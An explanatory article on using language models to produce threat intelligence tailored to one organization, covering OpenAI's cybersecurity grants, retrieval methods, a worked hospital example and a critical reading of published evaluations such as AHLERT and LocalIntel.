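# AI-produced threat intelligence tailored to individual organizations

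## What tailored threat intelligence is and why OpenAI asked for it

Threat intelligence is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their targets that helps a defender decide what to do. Security companies, government agencies and volunteers produce it, mostly for a broad audience, so a vendor's customers all get the same report. Tailored threat intelligence covers only the threats relevant to one organization, given the software it runs, the sector it works in and the defences it already has. Human analysts have long done this tailoring by hand. Large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text, could automate this work, and in June 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included the idea in a list of projects it was willing to fund.

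### How a report reaches a defender

*A SoK for SoCs*, a survey by Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), follows one imagined attack from start to finish. An employee opens an emailed PDF. A script in the file downloads malware, which contacts a server the attackers control, scans the internal network and finds a database service with a known flaw. The attackers exploit the flaw and send gigabytes of data out over an encrypted channel.

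The flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, has the public identifier CVE-2021-44228, and defenders call any such identifier a CVE. The attack also leaves traces called indicators of compromise, such as the address of the attackers' server and the hash of the malicious file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Analysts break the behaviour, from the booby-trapped attachment to the network scan, into attack techniques, which they usually label with codes from a public catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK. Techniques tend to last longer than a server address, which an attacker can change in minutes.

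The victim's analysts extract all this from their logs, remove whatever would identify the victim, and share the result. Some shared intelligence is open to everyone. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from public material such as vendor reports, news, social media and forums. The definition is loose in practice. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who work with paid intelligence, and one of them counted a podcast as OSINT.

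Suppose a hospital receives the report. The first person to read it probably works in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the hospital's systems and responds to attacks. According to Vasan and colleagues, the recipient checks that the report is authentic, works out whether it is relevant to its own infrastructure, asks whether its existing controls would detect the techniques, and then searches its network for signs that the attack is already under way. The authenticity check is the same for every recipient, but the other steps depend on facts about the hospital that the report's writers did not have.

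They also depend on who in the hospital is asking. A team lead at a bank told Bouwman and colleagues that the SOC wants indicators and techniques, while the risk department wants to know whether the criminals have the capability and intent to disrupt the business. An intelligence requirement is a question that an organization has decided its intelligence must answer. Only six of the 14 interviewees had set down criteria or requirements of this kind for judging their sources. This is a problem for anyone hoping to automate the work, because a system can't tailor a report to questions that nobody has written down.

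### Precision, recall and F1

Most tests of AI in this field report three numbers. Suppose 200 reports reach the hospital in a month and 20 of them matter to it. A filter selects 25 reports, including 15 of the 20 that matter.

Precision is the share of selected items that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of right items that the filter selected: 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

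$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A useless filter that forwards all 200 reports has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

F1 weighs precision and recall equally, but a hospital may not, since low precision wastes analysts' time and low recall means missed threats. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) measured how well models extract attackers' names and CVEs from reports, using correct answers that depended only on the report. When intelligence is tailored to a hospital, the correct answers depend on the hospital. A model could extract every CVE in a report correctly, and the hospital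 might run none of the affected software.

### Why general intelligence fits one defender badly

Most of the evidence here comes from studies of human practice between 2018 and 2023, so it describes the problem LLMs were supposed to solve rather than what they have done about it.

The obvious problem is volume. *No One Drinks From the Firehose* (de Smale, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of over 29,000 software vulnerabilities published in 2021. An organization that checked each one for relevance would have to make more than 500 checks a week, before looking for affected machines or testing patches. The researchers interviewed staff at 22 Dutch organizations in 2020, 14 in central government and eight in critical infrastructure such as drinking water and energy, and returned to 16 of them in 2022. None of the organizations tried to follow all the published vulnerability information,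 and none reported using even an aggregated source such as the US National Vulnerability Database.

Instead they let others choose. The Dutch national computer emergency response team (CERT) sends out about 1,200 advisories a year, which is less than 5% of published vulnerabilities. Mezzi and colleagues cite the study by De Smale and colleagues as showing that companies cut their raw intake of vulnerability information by 95%. But the original figure is "up to 95%", and it describes organizations that rely mainly on the CERT's advisories, not an average across companies.

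No interviewee could recall a security incident caused by having missed information about a known vulnerability, and the researchers conclude that ignoring most of this information may be a rational use of scarce staff. This counts against the more urgent arguments for tailoring. But the finding relies on interviewees' memories, and an organization that never received a notice would struggle to connect a later break-in to it.

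Even after a central team filters advisories, each organization still has to work out which ones matter to it. The Dutch CERT rates each vulnerability's general likelihood and impact, and 12 of the 22 organizations had asked to receive only advisories that matched their own IT assets. One respondent described dropping all other work whenever a top-rated advisory arrived, to find out what it meant for their organization. Another organization wrote its own advisories to suit its infrastructure, checking international sources against the opinions of trusted contacts. Generic severity scores are a poor substitute for this work. De Smale and colleagues cite a study by Allodi and Massacci in which ranking vulnerabilities by an older version of CVSS, the standard severity score, did no better than picking at random.

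Shared threat intelligence is also repetitive. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 6 million machine-readable threat records that ten public sources shared between 2014 and 2023. Within a single provider, 37.89% of the records were duplicates, and for the worst provider 68.74% were. Across providers, the figure was only 4.10%. So a defender with one feed gets many duplicates and still misses most of what the other feeds contain. The content was also thin, with malware signatures and URLs making up more than 90% of the records. Errors appeared in 19% of the data on threat actors, and only 0.09% of indicators came with a rule that a detection system could apply directly.

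Paid threat intelligence has the same problem. Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading commercial vendors, in a part of the market where subscriptions ran from roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, their indicators overlapped by an average of 2.5% to 4.0%, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one was on average more than a month behind the other. In 2018, a customer of one of these vendors might have received about 100 reports and 2,500 indicators a month.

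Customers worried instead about their analysts' time. One head of a SOC said a commercial source had negative value because most of its alarms were false and somebody had to investigate them. Nine of the 14 interviewees brought up whether a source covered their sector, and two had ended a contract because the vendor mostly covered a different one. A respondent in Japan found the market too centred on the United States. These buyers were paying for precision and hardly asking about recall, even though the tiny overlap suggests that recall was very poor.

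Threat intelligence with a narrower focus can provide more new information. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that shared malicious domain names during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems already covered 58.4% of the domains on the community's overall blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. This is at most suggestive for tailored intelligence, because the focus was a topic rather than an organization.

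Wealthy customers could already buy some tailored intelligence from human analysts. Contracts typically allowed about ten questions a year to the vendor's analysts. One interviewee had the same vendor analyst half-time, and that analyst gradually learned what the customer needed. An AI system would have to provide a similar service at a price a hospital could afford. Producers of threat intelligence have not automated much either. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners who generate and share threat intelligence at five organizations. The practitioners described largely manual work, and three of them used LLMs.

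### OpenAI's list and what it funded

OpenAI launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program with a $1 million fund, offering grants in increments of $10,000 as money, API credits (prepaid use of its models) or equivalents. The announcement listed 16 project ideas, such as patching vulnerabilities automatically and building decoys that trap attackers. The fifteenth was to produce "threat intelligence with salient and relevant information for defenders tailored to their organization."

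OpenAI gave no specific reason for this item. Its general argument started from the old saying that defenders must be right every time and attackers only once. OpenAI answered that defenders have coordination, which is more valuable than the attackers' freedom, and that defenders should get the benefit of the best AI first. Sharing intelligence is one of the plainest forms of coordination, but it tends to fail when recipients have to work out whether a report matters to them.

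The three adjectives in OpenAI's line describe different requirements. Relevance is the easiest to check. The Log4Shell report is relevant to the hospital if the hospital runs the vulnerable component or if the attackers target hospitals. Salience requires ranking the relevant reports. One about a flaw that criminals are exploiting this week, on a machine the hospital exposes to the internet, has to come before the history of a dormant group. Tailoring changes the content of a report, which has to name the hospital's own servers, take its existing defences into account and answer the questions it has asked. A filter can pick out relevant reports from those that already exist, but tailoring requires a model to write new text, which can contain false claims.

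OpenAI excluded offensive-security projects and strongly preferred practical tools, methods and processes. It also wanted grantees to license or distribute their work for the greatest public benefit, which is hard to do fully with tailored intelligence. A grantee could publish the tool, but could hardly publish a hospital's inventory of vulnerable machines or the reports the tool produced. The evaluation data would also be hard to share, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* tells applicants not to submit datasets that contain confidential information.

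OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024), published a year after the launch, reported over 600 applications and described eight projects. Most concerned the security of AI models or of code and software configuration. The project closest to threat intelligence was at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Alvaro Cardenas's group was comparing two kinds of autonomous defence agent, one built on general-purpose foundation models and the other trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The group also planned to study how the two could work together to improve network security and "the triage of threat information". Triage means deciding which incoming reports deserve attention and in what order, so it involves salience, but it was one aim of a project about responding to intruders. Another grantee, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, created a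 workshop on AI for open-source intelligence. The workshop trains investigators and students and does not produce intelligence for any particular defender.

None of the eight took up the fifteenth idea. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the company had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 research initiatives. It does not describe them all, so one of the others may concern tailored intelligence. The post also lists five new priority areas, which include software patching and the detection of advanced attackers but not threat intelligence. However, OpenAI wrote that its own AI-driven security agents supply its security teams with "precise, actionable intelligence", so it evidently saw a use for something similar in-house.

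In 2026 OpenAI increased the funding and narrowed its purpose. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it committed $10 million in API credits through the grant programme to teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the first four recipients: Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which do vulnerability research.

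In September 2026, OpenAI announced a far larger subsidy outside the grant programme. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised defenders of essential services $1 billion in subsidized access to OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity models and products, along with training and technical support. Operators in the United States come first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI's product page, *Daybreak*, describes a repeating six-step process of inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate and prove. The inventory describes one organization's own systems, which is half of what tailored intelligence needs. The later steps find and fix weaknesses in those systems, but no step covers identifying current attackers, such as those targeting hospitals this month.

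The latest offer is a little closer to the 2023 wording. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* (2026), eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service can each get $50,000 in credits for Daybreak models, with enough funding for up to 500 organizations. The stated aims include helping them prioritise emerging threats and find vulnerabilities. Each organization would get five times the basic 2023 grant, but to use a model rather than build a public tool.

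## How AI fits intelligence to one organization, and experiments on the fit

To tailor threat intelligence, an AI system needs reports about attackers and an organization profile, which describes the organization's machines and software, sector, defences and intelligence requirements. Such tailoring predates LLMs. *Cyber-All-Intel* (Mittal, Joshi and Finin, 2019) described a system that searched vulnerability databases, social media and dark-web markets and raised alerts to suit an organization's "system profile". LLMs can also read long reports in ordinary prose and write new ones for particular readers.

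### From a profile to a tailored report

Tailoring starts with a profile of the organization. Software can list many of the machines on its network, but people have to supply the intelligence requirements. *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* (2026) says that an operations centre needs to determine its stakeholders' requirements and build its process around them. Fewer than half of the buyers whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed had written down any such requirements.

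The system then collects reports and extracts whatever it can look up in the profile: product names and versions, CVEs, attacker groups, techniques and targeted sectors. Vendors may use different names for the same technique, so the system converts names to standard identifiers. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes this mapping and a rougher method, topic modelling, which groups reports by theme so analysts can start with the feeds that resemble active campaigns in their sector. Models make mistakes in extraction that carry over into every later step.

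Next, the system matches the extracted items against the profile and ranks the matches. A timeline in Mittal and colleagues shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date. Microsoft issued a patch for a serious Windows flaw on March 14, 2017. A hacker group leaked a working exploit a month later, and the WannaCry ransomware used it on May 12. An organization with unpatched machines had the same match throughout, but the match became far more urgent after the leak in April.

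In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches relevant documents, here both public reports and the organization's own records, and the model writes its answer from them. Tailoring therefore reverses the removal of identifying details that Vasan and colleagues describe. The recipient's system adds its own addresses and machine names to the report, which makes the result too sensitive to share again.

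Grounding means tying each statement to a retrieved source or to a real item in the profile, so an analyst can check it. A grounded statement can still be false, because the source may be wrong or the model may have misread it.

Finally, analysts mark reports as useful or useless, and the system adjusts its ranking or its profile of the organization. This feedback tends to improve precision more than recall, because analysts see the irrelevant reports the system sends them but not the relevant ones it wrongly discards.

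### Retrieval by meaning and by links

Most RAG systems search by similarity of meaning. They cut documents into passages, and a small model called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system turns the query into a vector $u$ too and compares it with each passage's vector $v$:

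$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The system scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the search's vector, which equals 1 when they point the same way. It then gives the highest-scoring passages to the model. A search for "booby-trapped PDF" can therefore find a passage about malicious attachments, even though the two share no words. Exact facts are harder to match because two sentences that differ only in a version number have nearly the same vector, yet that number may determine whether a hospital is in danger.

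Similarity search also works poorly when the answer depends on several documents. Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* that the relevant items may never appear together in one passage.

A knowledge graph handles this better. It stores facts as links between items. For example, a flaw *affects* a code library, the library *is part of* an image viewer, and the viewer *runs on* certain workstations. The system can follow these links from the flaw to the workstations, but it can only follow links that a person or model has recorded. Mittal and colleagues saw the two methods as complementary, since vectors lose explicit facts and graphs lose context. They attached a vector to each item in their graph, searched with the vectors and reasoned with the graph.

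### A hospital and three reports

Suppose a hospital's profile lists an email server, 40 radiology workstations with an image viewer, and a remote-access gateway that faces the internet and runs version 9.4 of its software. The hospital has also recorded a requirement to know which criminals are attacking hospitals and how they get in. Three reports arrive on the same morning.

One report describes spies who send fake invoices to shipping companies. Similarity search connects it to the hospital's email policy because both discuss suspicious attachments. But the spies target a different sector, so the system should rank this report low.

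Another report describes a flaw, with no known attacks, in a code library that opens medical images. The hospital's inventory doesn't list the library, so a search for its name finds nothing. A graph that links the library to the viewer finds all 40 workstations. This report deserves attention within days.

The last report describes ransomware criminals breaking into hospitals through a flaw in the gateway's software. It answers the hospital's question directly and ought to come first. But the flaw affects only versions before 9.2, and the inventory lists 9.4, so the system marks the hospital as unaffected and drops the report.

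In fact, the gateway broke down in the spring, and a technician replaced it with an old spare running version 9.0, but nobody updated the inventory. As a result, the hospital reads about the image library but not about the criminals who could get in that night.

The model read the report correctly, retrieved the right entry and compared the numbers accurately. It could have cited a source for every sentence of a note explaining its decision. A safer system would record when somebody last checked each entry, and would ask for confirmation before discarding a report about active attacks on the hospital's own sector. This would take some of the analysts' time, so the hospital would be trading precision for recall.

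### Testing the fit to a network

The most direct experiment on tailoring is AHLERT, a system that Prakash, Nour and colleagues built at Concordia University and Ericsson and describe in *Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (2026). It serves threat hunters, analysts who search their own network for attackers that automated alarms have missed. AHLERT turns a threat report into hunt leads, specific suggestions about what to look for and where.

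AHLERT starts with a graph built from MITRE ATT&CK and several thousand annotated reports of past incidents. When a new report comes in, the system splits it into pieces of evidence and looks up each piece in the graph by similarity and by following links. In one example, a passage matches the technique of creating scheduled tasks. The graph connects that technique to the hacking group APT41, then to other techniques the group uses and to one of its malicious programs. The model drafts leads from these matches and connections and checks them against a formal model of the defender's network. It discards leads that lack evidence or don't fit the network, merges near-duplicates and ranks the rest.

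The researchers tested AHLERT on four public reports on APT41 and a model network of 79 items, including 22 virtual machines, 14 servers and 13 firewalls. A domain expert prepared reference leads. Three fairly small language models then wrote leads, both on their own and as part of AHLERT. A generated lead counted as correct if its summary had a similarity of at least 0.82 to any reference lead. On average, AHLERT raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.85, precision from 0.40 to 0.87 and recall from 0.33 to 0.83.

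| Model | F1 alone | F1 in AHLERT | Human rating alone (of 100) | Human rating in AHLERT (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | about 0.60 | 1.00 | 78.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.78 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 0.26 | 0.76 | 68.6 | 71.5 |

AHLERT with GPT-4.1-mini got a perfect score because the expert started from its output when preparing the reference leads, so that output was largely being compared with itself. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge this and call the score an upper bound. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the average falls to 0.77 in AHLERT and to 0.24 for the unaided models, so the improvement gets slightly bigger.

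But leaving out one model doesn't remove the bias. The reference leads came from AHLERT's graph and network model and follow AHLERT's sentence format. Any model inside AHLERT works from the same materials, so its leads will resemble the references more closely whether or not they are better. The human ratings suggest that much of the gain comes from this resemblance. Qwen's F1 more than tripled, yet a domain expert rated its leads only 3 points higher. Foundation-Sec's rating rose by 2.9 points, and GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, rated both models' leads about 3 points higher.

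The human ratings have a different weakness because they did not measure how well the leads fit the network. The expert compared each lead with its source report and judged its relevance to the reported threat, the accuracy of its indicators and whether a hunter could act on it. The ratings therefore show that AHLERT's leads were only slightly better in general, but not whether they suited this particular defender.

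The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Adding the network model to graph retrieval raised mean F1 from 0.64 to 0.85, while adding it to the unaided models raised F1 only from 0.36 to 0.40. They attribute the difference to graph retrieval, which supplies concrete items for the system to tie to the network. This makes sense. In the hospital example, the inventory is no use until something connects the image library to the viewer. But the reference leads came from the complete system, so removing any part of it would make the output resemble them less. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network model made leads more useful or just more like the references.

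A separate check measured grounding directly, as the share of leads that named at least one item that exists in the model network. AHLERT raised this share from 70.8% to 78.6% for Qwen and from 73.4% to 82.4% for Foundation-Sec. GPT-4.1-mini had little room to improve and rose from 95.8% to 97.2%. The check is very lenient because it doesn't test whether the threat applies to the item. For example, a lead telling the hospital to search its email server for signs of the gateway attack would pass.

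Leniency does help when an inventory is outdated. A lead about the gateway would also pass, whatever version the hospital's entry listed. AHLERT also guards against missing entries by keeping all the leads if its network filter would discard every one. Both choices favour recall but let through leads that don't apply.

All of this comes from one attacker group and a network much smaller than a real hospital's. Prakash and colleagues have not yet tried AHLERT in a working SOC, and they list learning from analysts' feedback as future work.

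### How correct the tailored text is

AHLERT produces short leads, while an earlier system, LocalIntel, writes a whole report for the organization, including impact and countermeasures. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of AI agents in security by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), reports that LocalIntel is 93% accurate and that relevance falls by 27% without the organization's local knowledge. The original LocalIntel paper supports neither figure. If both were right, they would be the best evidence that tailoring works.

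A later version of *LocalIntel* (Mitra, Neupane and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 58 threat reports. The local knowledge came from five internal wikis, edited to remove personal information, and 326 confidential threat reports. Some of the 58 reports matched something in the local records and others, by design, matched nothing. Experts wrote a reference answer for each report, and ten language models produced answers for comparison.

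The 93% is the highest similarity between a model's answers and the experts' answers. That model scored 0.71 for correctness, and the highest correctness score of any model was 0.78. Similarity barely distinguished good models from bad ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.85 for similarity but only 0.46 for correctness. This is expected, because similar sentences can have opposite meanings, such as "the hospital is affected" and "the hospital is not affected".

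The 27% figure does not appear in the paper, and Mitra and colleagues report no run without local knowledge from which to calculate it. They asked three experts to rate the answers from 1 to 5, but published only how well the experts agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.65, which is substantial), not the ratings. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones would probably answer more correctly.

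The paper's worked example shows the method's appeal and its risks. According to a public report, a certain 4G router leaves a maintenance service open on port 5555, which gives outsiders full control. LocalIntel finds that the Denver office has this router. It then uses this information to search again, and finds two more flaws in the router and a planned firmware update. An analyst might have needed an hour to assemble all this.

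According to the wiki, Denver's router runs the maintenance service on port 22, and a different machine in the office uses port 5555 for a file-transfer program. LocalIntel's report states that the router uses port 22 *because of* the file-transfer program. The retrieved text doesn't make this connection, and the model had been instructed to include only what that text provided. The sentence would still pass a check like AHLERT's because every item in it is real.

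The report also gets a date wrong, this time because the organization's own records conflict. The maintenance entry lists the update under both "August 15th Monday" and "12-Aug-24". LocalIntel gave the date as Monday, August 15, 2024, without pointing out the contradiction, but the 15th was a Thursday. An analyst who followed the report might have prepared for the outage three days late.

### Retrieval or instructions

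AHLERT's results suggest that graph retrieval matters a great deal. Kabra and colleagues tested this more directly by having one model write threat-hunting plans from public reports and changing only the retrieval method. They compared plain similarity search with two forms of GraphRAG, Microsoft's graph-based system. They used no organization profile, so their study covers how to write a good plan but not how to tailor it to a particular defender.

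With a generic set of instructions, the three plans for one report scored 6, 24 and 23 out of 100. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the scores rose by 55 to 74 points, to 80, 79 and 78. With the new instructions, the choice of retrieval method changed the score by at most 2 points. Across nine reports, similarity search did better on five and GraphRAG on four, even though each comparison used the better of GraphRAG's two plans.

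The scoring exaggerates the effect of the instructions. The new instructions required real field names in every search query, a plan for limiting false alarms, and detections based on attackers' behaviour rather than internet addresses. The marking scheme gave points for the same things. The new plans were probably more useful, since a SOC wants working queries, but part of the increase in scores came from telling the model what would earn points. AHLERT has a similar problem, because one of its measures counts leads that open with a command, cite a technique or CVE and specify a scope, all of which its instructions require.

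The examiner, a model with only 8 billion parameters, was also unreliable. It made arithmetic errors when adding up its own scores, so the researchers had software redo the sums. It also seems not to have followed the marking scheme. The researchers counted how many detections would still work if the attackers replaced every address, domain and file in the report. All of GraphRAG's would, but only four of the 14 (29%) from similarity search would. The scheme capped plans below 30% at 3 out of 10 on each of two criteria, but the examiner gave the similarity search plan 8 and 9. With the caps applied, that plan's total would have been at most 67 instead of 78, and the retrieval method would have made a difference of up to 13 points.

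Even a 13-point difference may be noise. One GraphRAG method that had earlier scored 80 on the same report scored 71 in one run and 43 in another during the nine-report comparison. The instructions still seem to matter more than the retrieval method, though it is unclear by how much. This is relevant to AHLERT because Prakash and colleagues varied the retrieval method, the network model and the matching threshold, but never the wording of the instructions alone. Some of the improvement they attribute to the graph and the network model may come from better instructions, which would cost a hospital almost nothing to copy.

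## How accurately AI reads and cites open sources

Researchers have mostly tested how well AI reads general reports, without giving it an organization's profile. The scores therefore put an upper limit on how well a tailored report could fit a defender, but don't show that it would fit.

### Extracting facts from whole reports

Early results looked excellent, partly because the tests were easy. Mezzi and colleagues found that papers reporting precision of 0.83 to 0.89 had given models single sentences or paragraphs of 18 to 106 words. In March 2025 they published tests of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 full reports averaging 3,009 words. The models had to name the attacker group, the date its campaign began, the CVEs it exploited and how it got in.

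Without worked examples in their instructions, the models found 87% to 90% of the CVEs, but about three in ten of those they listed were wrong (a precision of 0.67 to 0.72). Deciding which CVEs the attackers used in a campaign is harder than finding the identifiers, which share one format and can be picked out with an ordinary text search. A long report also mentions flaws that the group exploited in earlier attacks, and other groups that use similar methods. Mezzi and colleagues attribute many of the errors to this surrounding material.

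They conclude that worked examples and fine-tuning (further training on labelled reports) help little, but their figures are more mixed. Examples raised F1 for CVEs by 0.03 to 0.06 in all three models, but lowered it for attackers' names. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's F1 from 0.71 to 0.87 for identifying how attackers got in, but cut its recall for CVEs from 0.90 to 0.63.

Models did far worse from memory, which is a good reason to use retrieval. Given only a group's name and description, the best model recalled 17% of the CVEs the group had exploited, and 79% of the CVEs it named were wrong.

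Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent, but this claim is weak for extraction. They repeated each task ten times and calculated an interval for the average score. They give the widest interval for extraction as 0.02, although one in their table is 0.03 after rounding. Averages vary less than single runs, and a model can make different mistakes each time and still get a similar score. Even so, a hospital that repeated an extraction would see little change in overall accuracy.

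### Misplaced confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each fragment of text it writes, and multiplying these gives its confidence in an answer. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Good calibration would be very useful to a hospital, which could accept every answer above 95% confidence and send the rest to an analyst. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group $b$ by its share of the answers:

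$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Mezzi and colleagues could obtain probabilities from only one of the three models, GPT-4o. Its expected calibration error (ECE) for CVEs was 0.28, where zero is perfect. They describe the model as overconfident, which is plausible, although ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. With a precision of 0.67, a model that assigned 95% probability to every CVE it listed would have an ECE of 0.28. In that case, the hospital's 95% rule would let through nearly all the mistakes.

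Worked examples raised GPT-4o's F1 for CVEs from 0.76 to 0.82 but worsened its calibration, increasing its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.28 to 0.35.

### Choosing which articles to read

Someone has to decide which articles are worth the effort before extracting information from them. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two fine-tuned models on this task, using 488 articles that Microsoft's analysts had already sorted. All four models were old by the time the study appeared.

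Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.36. These rates imply that 99 of the articles were relevant and that GPT-4o selected 273 articles, including 98 of the relevant ones. Despite the low precision, the analysts would have 215 fewer articles to read and would miss only one relevant article. By the same arithmetic, o3-mini selected 226 articles and missed nine relevant ones.

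Precision fell for all four models when they were given the full articles. GPT-4o selected 326 articles, including all 99 relevant ones. Longer texts may contain more that looks important, as in the study by Mezzi and colleagues.

The analysts judge relevance by Microsoft's general criteria, not one customer's needs. They accept an article if it contains enough information about an attack, then rank it from 1 (most urgent) to 5 by the type of threat and target. A phishing campaign against any industry gets a 1. The report about spies sending fake invoices to shipping companies would therefore get a 1, although the hospital has almost no use for it. The models matched the analysts' exact rank 55% to 60% of the time, but even a model that always matched it could rank reports badly for the hospital.

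GPT-4o's precision was 0.82 for indicators of compromise. It typically erred by mistaking a software revision's identifier for the hash of a malicious file, since both are long strings of letters and digits. For attack techniques, precision was only 0.28 and recall 0.23. Articles often describe behaviour without giving the technique's code, so the model has to infer the technique, and experts can disagree about the right one. This weakness matters for tailoring because a hospital's check of its own defences and AHLERT's hunt leads both depend on the techniques.

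### What outside checks add

Microsoft addresses these errors with the Threat Research Agent, which its analysts use in their daily work. A model starts from one article, writes search queries and collects related material from the web and private databases. Other steps filter this material, draft a report and check its technical details against outside sources such as VirusTotal, a service that combines scan results from many antivirus engines. Experts then review the draft, and their corrections go into the instructions for later drafts.

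The gains in accuracy are much smaller than the paper's text suggests. The agent's improvement in indicator precision is given as 26 percentage points in the text, but in the results table it is about 2.6 points for GPT-4o, from 0.824 to 0.850, and 2 to 5 points across the four models. For techniques, GPT-4o's precision rose from 0.28 to 0.31, while its recall fell from 0.23 to 0.22. GPT-4o also took almost four times as long with the agent.

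Written descriptions of attackers improved more. The relevance score of GPT-4o's descriptions rose from 1.5 to 2.9 out of 5. GPT-4o also scored them, though Chen and colleagues had adjusted the scoring instructions until its scores agreed with experts' more than 95% of the time. These figures warrant some caution because the table gives two different models running inside the agent identical scores on all six criteria.

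In one of the paper's sample reports, the agent noted that many MikroTik routers had a blank administrator password. This impressed an analyst who had read several articles and missed it. In another report, on a newly exploited flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software, VirusTotal had a record of only one of the four malicious files. Checking files against VirusTotal helps least when a threat is new. The report's only advice on the flaw came from a standard list and could have gone to any customer: use a Microsoft product for managing vulnerabilities.

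### When sources disagree

A model can read each source correctly and still make mistakes when combining them. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* studied these failures in newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and sorted them into three types: false links between things that merely appear together, confusion over contradictory sources, and poor handling of threats unlike those in the training data.

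In a case of the first kind, attackers were exploiting one of the many CVEs listed in a regular Microsoft security bulletin, and GPT-5 inferred that they had exploited all the others in the same campaign. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, advisories contradicted each other. Some said that the patches removed the threat, while others warned that back doors installed earlier would survive them. A hospital that followed the reassuring advisories could have patched its server while the intruders still had access to it.

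The researchers tested two sets of remedies. The first improves retrieval by dating each claim, preferring recent evidence, removing near-identical reports and drawing on several publishers. The second constrains the model's reasoning, for instance by requiring it to quote evidence for every link and flag when there is too little evidence. The table gives the share of cases in which general-purpose models showed some of the failures most relevant here.

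| Failure | No remedy | Better retrieval | Stricter reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Old evidence contradicts new | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Some sources are over-represented | 7.7% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| The threat is of a new kind | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| The model overlooks the local environment | 7.8% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.2% |

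Retrieval helps most with settling conflicts between sources and helps little with new kinds of threat, for which there may be no good document to retrieve. The improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers designed the remedies around the failures they had found and seem to have tested them on the same set of tasks.

Another of their remedies would need changes before it could be used to tailor intelligence to an organization. It alters details that shouldn't affect a conclusion, such as the date or the victim's industry, and treats any answer that changes as unreliable. This makes sense for identifying who carried out an attack, but an answer about whether a hospital should worry ought to change with the victim's industry.

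### Newer models and better-organized data

Structured workflows also improve the accuracy of newer models. *POLAR* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that separates the threats in a report, looks up each one in public databases, rates its severity, forecasts whether attackers will exploit it and recommends countermeasures. The system raised GPT-5's F1 for techniques from 0.55 to 0.86 and for CVEs from 0.65 to 0.83. These scores aren't comparable with Microsoft's, because the tasks and the correct answers differ. The two studies of GPT-5 share several authors, so they are not independent evidence.

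POLAR helped least with identifying the affected systems. GPT-5's F1 on this task rose only from about 0.77 to 0.78, which was the lowest of its seven scores with POLAR. Tailoring particularly depends on this information, because a report that names the wrong product won't match the hospital's inventory.

*CTIFoundry* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) organizes source material before an AI agent searches it. In the paper's baseline, the agent searches the same material as plain files, using ordinary computer commands. CTIFoundry matches the different names that vendors give the same attacker group, records exactly where each passage came from, and stores the official links between public catalogues, such as the link from a CVE to the type of programming weakness behind it. It also gives the agent seven search tools and written advice on using them.

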